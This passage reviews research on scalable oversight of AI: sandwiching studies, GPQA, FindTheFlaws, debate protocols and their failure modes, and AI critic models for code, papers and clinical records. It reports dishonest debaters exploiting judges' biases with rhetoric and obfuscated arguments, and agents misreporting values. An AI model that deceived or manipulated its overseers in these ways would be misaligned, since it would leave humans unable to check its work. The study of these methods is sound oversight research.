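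For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

People with the suggestions averaged 73%, and those without averaged 74%. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, the average could easily have been several points higher or lower.

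After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research was of some use. But confidence in wrong answers rose even among the 39 participants in the second round of the study, who earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An AI answer usually makes several claims, and many of them can be true even if the conclusion is false. A person who confirms three minor claims may feel that they have checked the answer. One Lojban question asked which of two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral was better. One check GPT-4 suggested was to look up the words for "at the funeral", but both translations began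 with those words, so the check could not show which was right. Specialists judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Confirmation bias is a reasonable explanation, but the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which web sources are misleading. People who had never seen its answer might then have moved towards the same wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how people's confidence changes on the same questions with and without an AI answer.

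Professional experience did not significantly predict the answers, but this is poor evidence that experience does not matter. Only 16 of the 116 participants reported training or work in medicine, and 10 in law. The analysis also estimated a single effect of medical experience across all four subjects, so the questions on law and Lojban would have diluted any advantage a nurse or doctor had in surgery.

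### GPQA and the gap between specialists and outsiders

A sandwiching experiment needs questions that specialists can answer and outsiders cannot. In 2023, Rein and colleagues published such a set, GPQA, which contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them, and the researchers then tested how well other specialists and outsiders could answer them.

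*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, although they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could use the web freely. Guessing would give 25%.

The gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in these scores. If everyone either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random, the share of questions they know is (score − 25%) / 75%, which gives 53% for the specialists and 12% for the non-experts.

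*USA* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as agents, describes the non-experts as holders of PhDs in other sciences. If so, they were as highly credentialed as the specialists, were used to scientific work, and had half an hour to look things up. An official who knew only that two applicants had PhDs in a natural science could not have predicted which would score 65% and which 34%.

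GPQA tests whether people can answer a question, which may be harder than finding an error in someone else's answer. It also sought questions that outsiders would get wrong, so the gap between experts and outsiders is probably smaller in ordinary scientific work.

A sandwiching experiment needs a model that scores between non-experts and specialists, as GPT-4 did with 39% when GPQA came out. Models have since passed the specialists. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists scores of about 95% for the leading models on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Specialists would therefore score higher on it than the 65% they scored on the full set, so that figure is not directly comparable with the models' 95%. But a score of 95% leaves hardly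 any room for experts to do better than the model.

### FindTheFlaws

Scoring people only on whether their verdicts are right does not show whether they found the actual error. An overseer could reject the methotrexate summary because of a misspelt street name and still get full marks. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides five sets of correct and flawed solutions, most of them with notes on where the error is or what is wrong.

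The errors come from several sources:

- For science, GPT-4 drafted false solutions to GPQA Diamond questions. Specialists revised most of them so that the errors would fool a non-expert who had a calculator and could search the web.
- For medicine, the researchers collected GPT-4's own long answers to exam questions, four-fifths of which it had got wrong, and clinicians described the problems.
- For law, surgery and Lojban, at least two specialists went through AI-written arguments sentence by sentence.
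- For programming, GPT-4 planted subtle bugs in working programs, and the researchers ran tests to confirm that each program failed.
- For mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 planted errors in correct solutions, and the researchers reviewed each one.

Recchia and colleagues also measured how well experts recognised flawed material. The table converts their figures into detection and false alarm rates.

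| Material | Checked by | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programs | Programmers | 97.8% | 0.9% |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | Majority vote of three clinicians | 89.7% | 8.5% |
| Sentences in Lojban arguments | One specialist | 86.7% | 1.2% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | One lawyer | 81.6% | 3.6% |
| Whole medical answers | One clinician | 44.4% | 8.1% |

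Programmers could prove a program wrong by finding an input that made it fail, and the researchers asked for such an input whenever someone rejected a program. Clinicians had no equivalent test. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search online, but a single clinician still missed more than half of the flawed answers, with a d′ of about 1.3.

These questions were unusually hard because the researchers had picked ones that GPT-4 usually got wrong. Most of the clinicians had also trained in the UK, while the answer key followed American practice. But the researchers had already excluded 97 questions on which neither of two clinicians chose the answer in the key, which probably made the clinicians look better.

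Finding the specific error was harder still. The clinician's description matched the reference note in only 34% of the flawed answers. However, an AI model classified the matches and may have marked some correct descriptions as wrong because of their wording.

In the medical set, seven licensed UK doctors and two who had not yet completed the licensing process each answered some of the questions. Their agreement with the answer key ranged from 50.7% to 58.8%. The two without a licence both scored 57.1%, tying for second among the nine. They answered only 35 questions each, so their scores could easily be off by eight points, but the results don't suggest that the licence made a difference. Range restriction also limits this comparison, since all nine had a medical education.

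Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model had got most of the questions wrong. After that, one clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the model less (the rate fell from 69% to 58%) and with the answer key more (it rose from 46% to 58%). The other clinicians' rates barely changed. An accurate warning about a system's error rate may therefore help some overseers and not others, though the later questions could just have suited the clinician who improved.

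FindTheFlaws contains no results for non-experts, so it provides material for sandwiching experiments but is not one itself. Some of that material is already becoming less useful, because sandwiching needs experts who outperform the model. Almost all the models that Recchia and colleagues tested in early 2025 did better than a single clinician on the medical answers. Specialists clearly outperformed every model only on Lojban, and newer models may have closed that gap too.

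### When no expert stands above the model

If a model is better than every available expert, non-experts can still question it and be convinced by its answers, but nobody can run the outer loop to check whether they were right. Even the answer key becomes doubtful. The specialists who reviewed GPQA Diamond for FindTheFlaws disagreed with the question writers on seven of its 198 questions. A model that scores 95% gets about ten wrong, so a mismatch with the key could be an error in either the model's answer or the key.

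Researchers would then have to assume that a method that worked on weaker models still works. Bowman and colleagues hope to support that assumption by showing success on many kinds of tasks with increasingly capable models. This would be real evidence, but some of the methods that have worked so far depend on the model's weaknesses. In the study with 192 participants, many who caught an error did so because the model contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that relying on contradictions would probably fail with a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent or that is skilled at deception. Looking up a quotation should be more reliable with stronger models, because the text stays the same, provided that it contains the answer and the person can understand it.

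Researchers can always recreate the gap by restricting participants, as Bowman and colleagues did with the five-minute limit on QuALITY. The experts are then the people who have read the story, and no model can surpass them by much. But the participants lacked only a text they would have understood, so such an experiment cannot show how people would cope with a proof or a research plan that no living expert can follow.

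## Can debate between AI systems make up for a judge's lack of expertise?

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. A judge who could never have found the flaw in an answer may recognise it once a capable opponent points it out. In experiments, this has worked best when the judge lacked access to a text they could easily have understood. There is much less evidence that it works when the judge lacks the knowledge or skill to follow the subject.

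### Checking one step of a long argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two copies of a system answer a question and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards that copy. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, so the judge does most of their work during training.

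The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. There are six below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose that a debater called Alice says there are seven, and that she must split the range in half whenever her opponent, Bob, disputes a number:

1. Alice says that four of the primes are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. Bob disputes the three.
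2. Alice says that one prime is between 8 and 11 and two are between 12 and 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice says that there is one prime in the pair 12 and 13, and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the claim about 14 and 15.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

The judge only had to add pairs of small numbers and test a single number at the end. For the primes below about a million, the debate would take 20 splits, while a judge working alone would have to test about a million numbers. If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too, so Bob always has something to dispute, but he has to know which half is wrong.

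Irving and colleagues generalise the example with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Their judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If this judge sees one answer with a supporting proof, it can decide problems in the class NP, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. If it instead watches two debaters argue for a polynomial number of turns, and both play optimally, it can decide any problem in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Two perfect players can settle this by playing one game, which a beginner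 can score.

The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best move, which for the hardest of these problems could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also allows a different judge for each problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

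In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that nobody has managed to factor. A quick test proves that factors exist. A dishonest debater claims that there are none, because the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but finding out which would require progress on the unsolved problem of factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest proof is visibly easier to check. In their physics debates, the honest and dishonest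 arguments looked much more alike.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. A step the judge checks at random has a 99% chance of being correct, compared with 100% in an honest argument. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 95 steps, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

The problem also limits what an expert can pass on to a layperson. A radiologist may be rightly confident that a shadow on a scan is harmless because it resembles hundreds of harmless shadows they have seen. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often trust their concepts because of experience, which they cannot always turn into steps that a layperson could verify. An AI system that has learned from millions of scans could have the same difficulty and lose the debate even though it is right.

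*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part until it reaches a step that a person can judge.

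If the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which, the estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. The part the prover picks to dispute is probably true, in which case the estimate is only ten points too low and the prover gains little. Under the old rules, the honest debater had to choose a part to attack, and would have picked a true one nine times out of ten.

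Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average without using vastly more computing power than a dishonest prover, as long as each claim has only a few parts. The result requires honest provers to have what the paper calls a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probability of its parts. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it still holds even if nearly a sixth of all the studies are worthless. A proof with 100 essential steps is far less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments.

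This is a reasonable trade for safety, but it could exclude much of mathematics and engineering, where one wrong step often invalidates the whole result. The protocol still assumes that the person judges the final step correctly. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

### When the judge has not read the text

In 2018, language models could barely hold a conversation, so nobody could test debate with systems that reasoned better than people. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving debaters information that the judge could not see, so that the debaters would know more than the judge rather than reason better. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from only six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an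 honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

The first experiments with human judges were less encouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story from the QuALITY reading test. In some rounds the workers had only the story. In others they also had short extracts selected by writers who had read it, with or without a written argument for each answer. The workers were most accurate when they had the extracts without the arguments, so the arguments did not help.

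One possible reason was that the arguments did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added counter-arguments, gave people more time, and used only the 16 judges who had done best in a trial run. These judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with only the story and extracts, and 72.2% with the arguments and counter-arguments as well. The difference was not significant.

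Debate did better when judges could question the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The judges could not read the story, but debaters could show them short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate.

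The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who use AI systems are often in a similar position, because they must decide whether to accept one model's answer. However, the consultant in the experiment argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and most AI systems people would actually use are wrong far less often.

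Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. In the consultancies, they rejected 60% of the wrong answers and roughly 12% of the right ones. In about half of the consultancies where the judge made a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to supply it.

This result does not necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Michael and colleagues had no group that saw quotations from both sides without arguments, and Parrish and colleagues found that extracts alone were useful. The amount of quotation cannot explain the difference between debate and consultancy, because consultants revealed more of the story than debaters (5.8% compared with 3.5%). It may matter more that, in a debate, an opponent picked some of the quotations.

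When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy: judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% accurate in consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at deceiving judges, who rejected 87% of its wrong answers but also 26% of its right ones. Current models argue much better, so this result is of limited use for predicting how they would debate.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues also gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, but their debaters were language models. According to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise found that judges became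 more accurate as training made the debaters stronger. When each side made only one statement, the judge saw the same format whether the models had trained as debaters or as consultants, but was more accurate with the debaters. Training against an opponent apparently taught the models to argue more informatively.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges and included tasks in which no text was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant an answer to defend. They also compared debate with letting the judge answer directly, which is a fairer test of whether debate is worth using. Debate did better than direct answering when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed on the other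 tasks.

### When the judge does not know the subject

A debater can supply information the judge lacks by quoting it. If two AI systems disagree about whether a discharge summary should say "methotrexate once daily", one of them can quote the original prescription, and anyone who can read will see that it says "once weekly". It is much harder for a debater to make up for a skill the judge lacks. If the systems disagree about whether a faint shadow on a mammogram is a tumour, pointing to the shadow will not help a judge who cannot interpret the image.

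*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* lies somewhere in between. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

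Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. With a single consultant, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate clearly outperformed consultancy among people with mainstream views (71.1% compared with 55.9%), but the difference among sceptics was smaller and not significant (69.0% compared with 64.3%).

Consultants did the most harm to judges who already had the right answer. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 49% of the time. Debate gave these judges some protection because one debater defended their answer. Part of the benefit may have come from information the judges had not seen, since the debaters could cite sources.

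Carro and colleagues tested debate without giving the debaters a hidden text. Their human experiments had 507 participants, none of them experts in the topics. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

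Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was still low. With 92 judges in the debate group, the 95% confidence interval for the 57.6% is about 47.5% to 67.7%. That range includes the 50% expected from a coin toss, so it is not clear that these judges ended up better than chance. Part of their gain may also be due to chance, because they started unusually low.

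The table compares the human experiments for which accuracies are available.

| Experiment | What the judges lacked | Comparison | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | Time to read a story | 74.8% with extracts alone | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Access to a story | 74% with a consultant | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Access to a story | 80% with a consultant | 78% |
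| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of COVID-19 research | 60.0% with a consultant | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | Knowledge of a technology | 48.8% with a consultant | 57.6% |

Combining the independent verdicts of several judges seemed to help more than having them discuss the question. When Carro and colleagues put people into small groups and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

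The title's claim that weaker AI models do not benefit from debate is a little too strong. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But most of these AI judges already knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, so they had less to gain from debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often before debate than the human judges were afterward.

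Even in this experiment, people mainly lacked facts. One disputed point was whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. Anyone can understand that question, and a reliable source would settle it. No experiment in the table required people to decide a dispute whose last step they could not have followed, such as a step in an advanced proof. The physics debates came closer, and Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments in them.

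### When debaters use rhetoric

Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which AI debaters, trained in front of a weaker AI judge, also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested how easily a debater could exploit the weaknesses of human judges.

The experiment used four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts. Each of the 369 participants, who had not read the story, read one debate of six speeches and chose a culprit. They earned a bonus if they chose correctly.

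In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which meant building its later speeches around the facts it had presented at the start;
- logical fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the other side's argument;
- jargon, meaning legal or technical language that added no evidence;
- verbosity, meaning more words and supporting detail than the argument needed.

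The researchers sometimes applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing the innocent suspect, which let them separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant by itself. Only about 75 people read each kind of manipulated debate, too few to show which technique worked best.

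The researchers also kept a manipulated version of a debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way. Jargon added at random would probably have less influence. But training selects in a similar way, because it rewards whatever wins, so the 8.6-point shift may be a reasonable estimate of what a trained debater could achieve. It could also be too low, since nobody had trained these debaters against people or adapted the speeches to individual judges.

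A more basic problem is that the debates hardly helped judges find the culprit. Judges were right about 52% of the time overall and about 51% in debates without manipulation, based on figures from Liu and colleagues. One reason is that, for each story, the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers most often suspected, so the correct answer started at a disadvantage.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. If the two stories in which the real culprit's accuser spoke first happened to be easier, that would produce the same gap.

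People were poor at noticing the techniques. Afterwards, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed some bias in the way a side argued, compared with 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. That gives a d′ of about 0.2, which is close to no ability to tell the two kinds of debate apart. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. A judge who recognises a trick can discount that speech but still has to work out who the culprit is.

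Participants who reported more relevant experience were not more accurate, and they were not consistently less influenced by the rhetoric. This held for experience of judging debates and of taking part in them, knowledge of detective stories and puzzles, and familiarity with the particular technique. People who were very familiar with detective stories were less accurate than those who were not (42% compared with 58%), but with so many comparisons, that could easily be chance.

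This is weak evidence about professional expertise. The participants reported their own experience, and the questions were about debating and puzzles, which are very different from a medical specialty or a career in criminal investigation. If a debate contained too little evidence to identify the culprit, a detective might not have done better.

Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulated speaker. Confidence was a more useful guide in the experiments of Carro and colleagues, where judges who put theirs at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same analysis. The results probably differ because the detective stories had an especially tempting wrong suspect, which made many people confident about the wrong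 person.

### What a debate judge must be able to do

Debate spares the judge much of the work of suspecting errors, because the opponent points them out, but the judge still has to verify them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute about a large change to a computer program that narrows down to which version of a software library the company is running. A judge can settle this without reading the program or being able to find a bug, but they need to know what a library version is and have a trustworthy way to look it up. If they have to ask one of the debaters, they still can't verify the claim.

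The judge may not have to understand every term. Irving and colleagues give an example from abstract mathematics in which both sides accept three statements about objects called functors but disagree about whether a fourth follows. Someone who has never heard of a functor could still check the logic, though they doubt that people can do this reliably. A statement that looks like a simple deduction can hide a change of meaning that only a mathematician would notice.

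Judges also need the patience to let the other side reply. In an example from *AI safety via debate*, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds better. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The answer that seems obvious changes with each reply, so a judge who stopped early could choose either place. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a third of the mistaken verdicts in debates came from judges who ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds. In 38% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. These categories overlap and cover only about two dozen debates, but a compulsory extra round would be an easy remedy for the early endings.

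A judge who faces a long argument that neither side can fault should be able to say that the debate has settled nothing, particularly if one bad step would make the argument fail. When Parrish and colleagues changed the incentives so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong answers in the debates with counter-arguments fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but correct answers also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%. That trade-off would be worthwhile when choosing a dose of methotrexate, but perhaps not when recommending a film.

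A judge needs subject expertise to the extent that the last step of the debate requires it. A hospital clerk could decide a debate that ends with a quotation from a prescription. If the debate ends with a faint shadow on a mammogram, the judge needs to be able to read mammograms, however well the two systems argue. Organisers therefore have to know roughly what the judge will need to assess at the end before they choose one, and with a new kind of question this may be something they didn't expect.

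Among people who can follow the last step, the best way to choose judges is probably by their record of correct verdicts. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of the debates between people, and the top two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates. Some of these judges were probably lucky, so anyone choosing judges this way should test them again on new debates with known answers, including some where the wrong side is more eloquent.

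## Can AI critics find the errors that the overseer would miss?

A critic model is an AI system that points out possible flaws in another system's output. Critics often find errors that people miss, but they also report flaws that do not exist, and they can fail to notice when information is missing. An overseer who works with a critic has to identify the false reports alone, whereas in a debate an opponent has a reason to expose them.

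### Planted flaws in summaries and code

The early evidence came from OpenAI, where Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model on human-written criticisms of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Writers then produced misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and other people listed everything wrong with them. People who could see up to eight of the model's criticisms found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone.

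People who had the model's help also made more mistakes. The writers of the summaries considered 71% of their comments valid, compared with 73% for people without help. Because people with help wrote more comments, the number of valid comments per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and these figures imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic for computer code called CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The training went roughly like this:

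1. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly.
3. AI models wrote several critiques of the altered code, and the contractor rated them.
4. A second model learned to predict the ratings, and the critic learned to write critiques that this model scored highly.

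OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that someone who has just planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique has caught it. When McAleese and colleagues left out the planted bugs, raters agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics performed much worse.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors reviewing Python code, who reported a median of five years' experience with the language. The contractors took about fifty minutes per review and could run the code and look things up. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments, and secondly because they had gaps in their knowledge, for example of a particular software library.

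Contractors saw two solutions to a hard problem from a programming competition and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the tests, without running any code. An early version of the critic did not significantly help them, and apparently couldn't find the bugs either.

### Real flaws and invented ones

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location started with "/safedir", so it would also open a file in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT caught this, but in the same critique it objected that the code opened files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything more. An overseer needs some knowledge of programming to see that the first comment describes a security hole and the second is a quibble.

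Critics that make more claims catch more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each comment. A larger bonus produced more complete critiques with more false claims. They did not know which size of bonus would help human raters most.

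When contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft, their finished critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented flaws, though more than contractors produced without help. They often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove false claims rather than find more bugs.

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a newer critic to review every proposed change to its own code. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the developers explain that they accepted somewhat fewer catches in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers will stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want comments that score highly on:

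P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The effort needed to check an AI critic's comment depends on who checks it. A security engineer might check a comment in a minute that would take a beginner all afternoon, so it could be worth showing to the engineer but not to the beginner.

Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the critic's comments. This figure only roughly indicates how many comments were correct, since a programmer can follow a wrong comment or ignore a correct one.

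### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Newer critics can review whole research papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through eleven AI reviewers, counting different settings of the same model separately. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. All eleven together caught 93. The *BMJ*'s human reviewers found only about 30% of planted major errors, but those were different errors in different papers, so the comparison is very rough.

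GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the planted errors with 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct, so the false alarm rate is unknown, though some of these comments probably describe real flaws in the original papers. The combined score of 93 comes from 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, but an editor would still have far too many to check.

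The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted from one paper the information about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance, and their statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. No system pointed out the gap. Without this information, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only those that gave the results they wanted. A psychologist who expects to see such a statement might well have asked for it, but the experiment had no human reviewers. Litvak tested the models between March and June 2026, and newer ones may do better.

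### Clinical actions and rare errors

A high detection rate is not enough when errors are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six AI models on records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a simulated hospital system, such as ordering medicines. Ghafouri made 416 faulty versions of the records, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. The models judged the correct and faulty records separately and named the step they suspected. Anyone can download these six models, but none was among the leading models of 2026.

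When the models were given only the agent's final answer, they could not distinguish faulty records from correct ones, and they flagged over half of the correct ones. An agent that skips a laboratory test can still give the same answer as one that runs it. The models did much better with the full record, including the hospital system's replies. Google's Gemma 3, one of the two best, flagged 85% of the faulty records and 3% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 2.9.

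Even so, Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest model's warnings would be correct if 1% of records contained an error, and 63% if 5% did. An overseer would have to tell the correct warnings from the false ones.

The hardest errors to catch were those in which the agent misreported a value from the patient's record, and the models flagged only 49% of them. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the model's explanation included the contradiction between the value and the record. An overseer could have caught these nine errors by reading the explanations, but not from the verdicts alone.

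MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none. A simple program with fixed rules caught every skipped laboratory test because its rules listed the test required before each order. The program and a majority vote of the AI models together caught 97% of all the planted errors.

A critic can also point to the right sentence but be unable to tell whether it is wrong. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 small and medium-sized models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence. The models saw each note separately and got credit only if they flagged the note with the error and cleared the other. Random guessing would succeed on about 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. They often quoted the relevant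 sentence but gave the same verdict on both versions. So an overseer should not treat the fact that a critic quoted a sentence as evidence that the sentence is wrong.

### Flaws in research plans

An overseer can check a reported laboratory value against the patient's record, but whether a research plan is flawed may be a matter of judgment. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and used AI to plant one flaw in each. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Models compared the original with the altered version and chose the sounder one, then did so again with the order reversed.

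Anthropic's Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy, so models would presumably do better on a typical selection. But an overseer rarely has a sound copy to compare with a flawed plan. When Opus 5 rated each design separately, it gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. The researchers estimate that the planted flaw is real and consequential in 86% of the pairs, based on reviews by people with graduate training in machine learning.

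The models often noticed the flaw and then explained it away. They tended to prefer a flawed design if it seemed more specific, more transparent or more conventional. One model noticed an information leak in a flawed design but counted the open disclosure of the leak in the design's favour.
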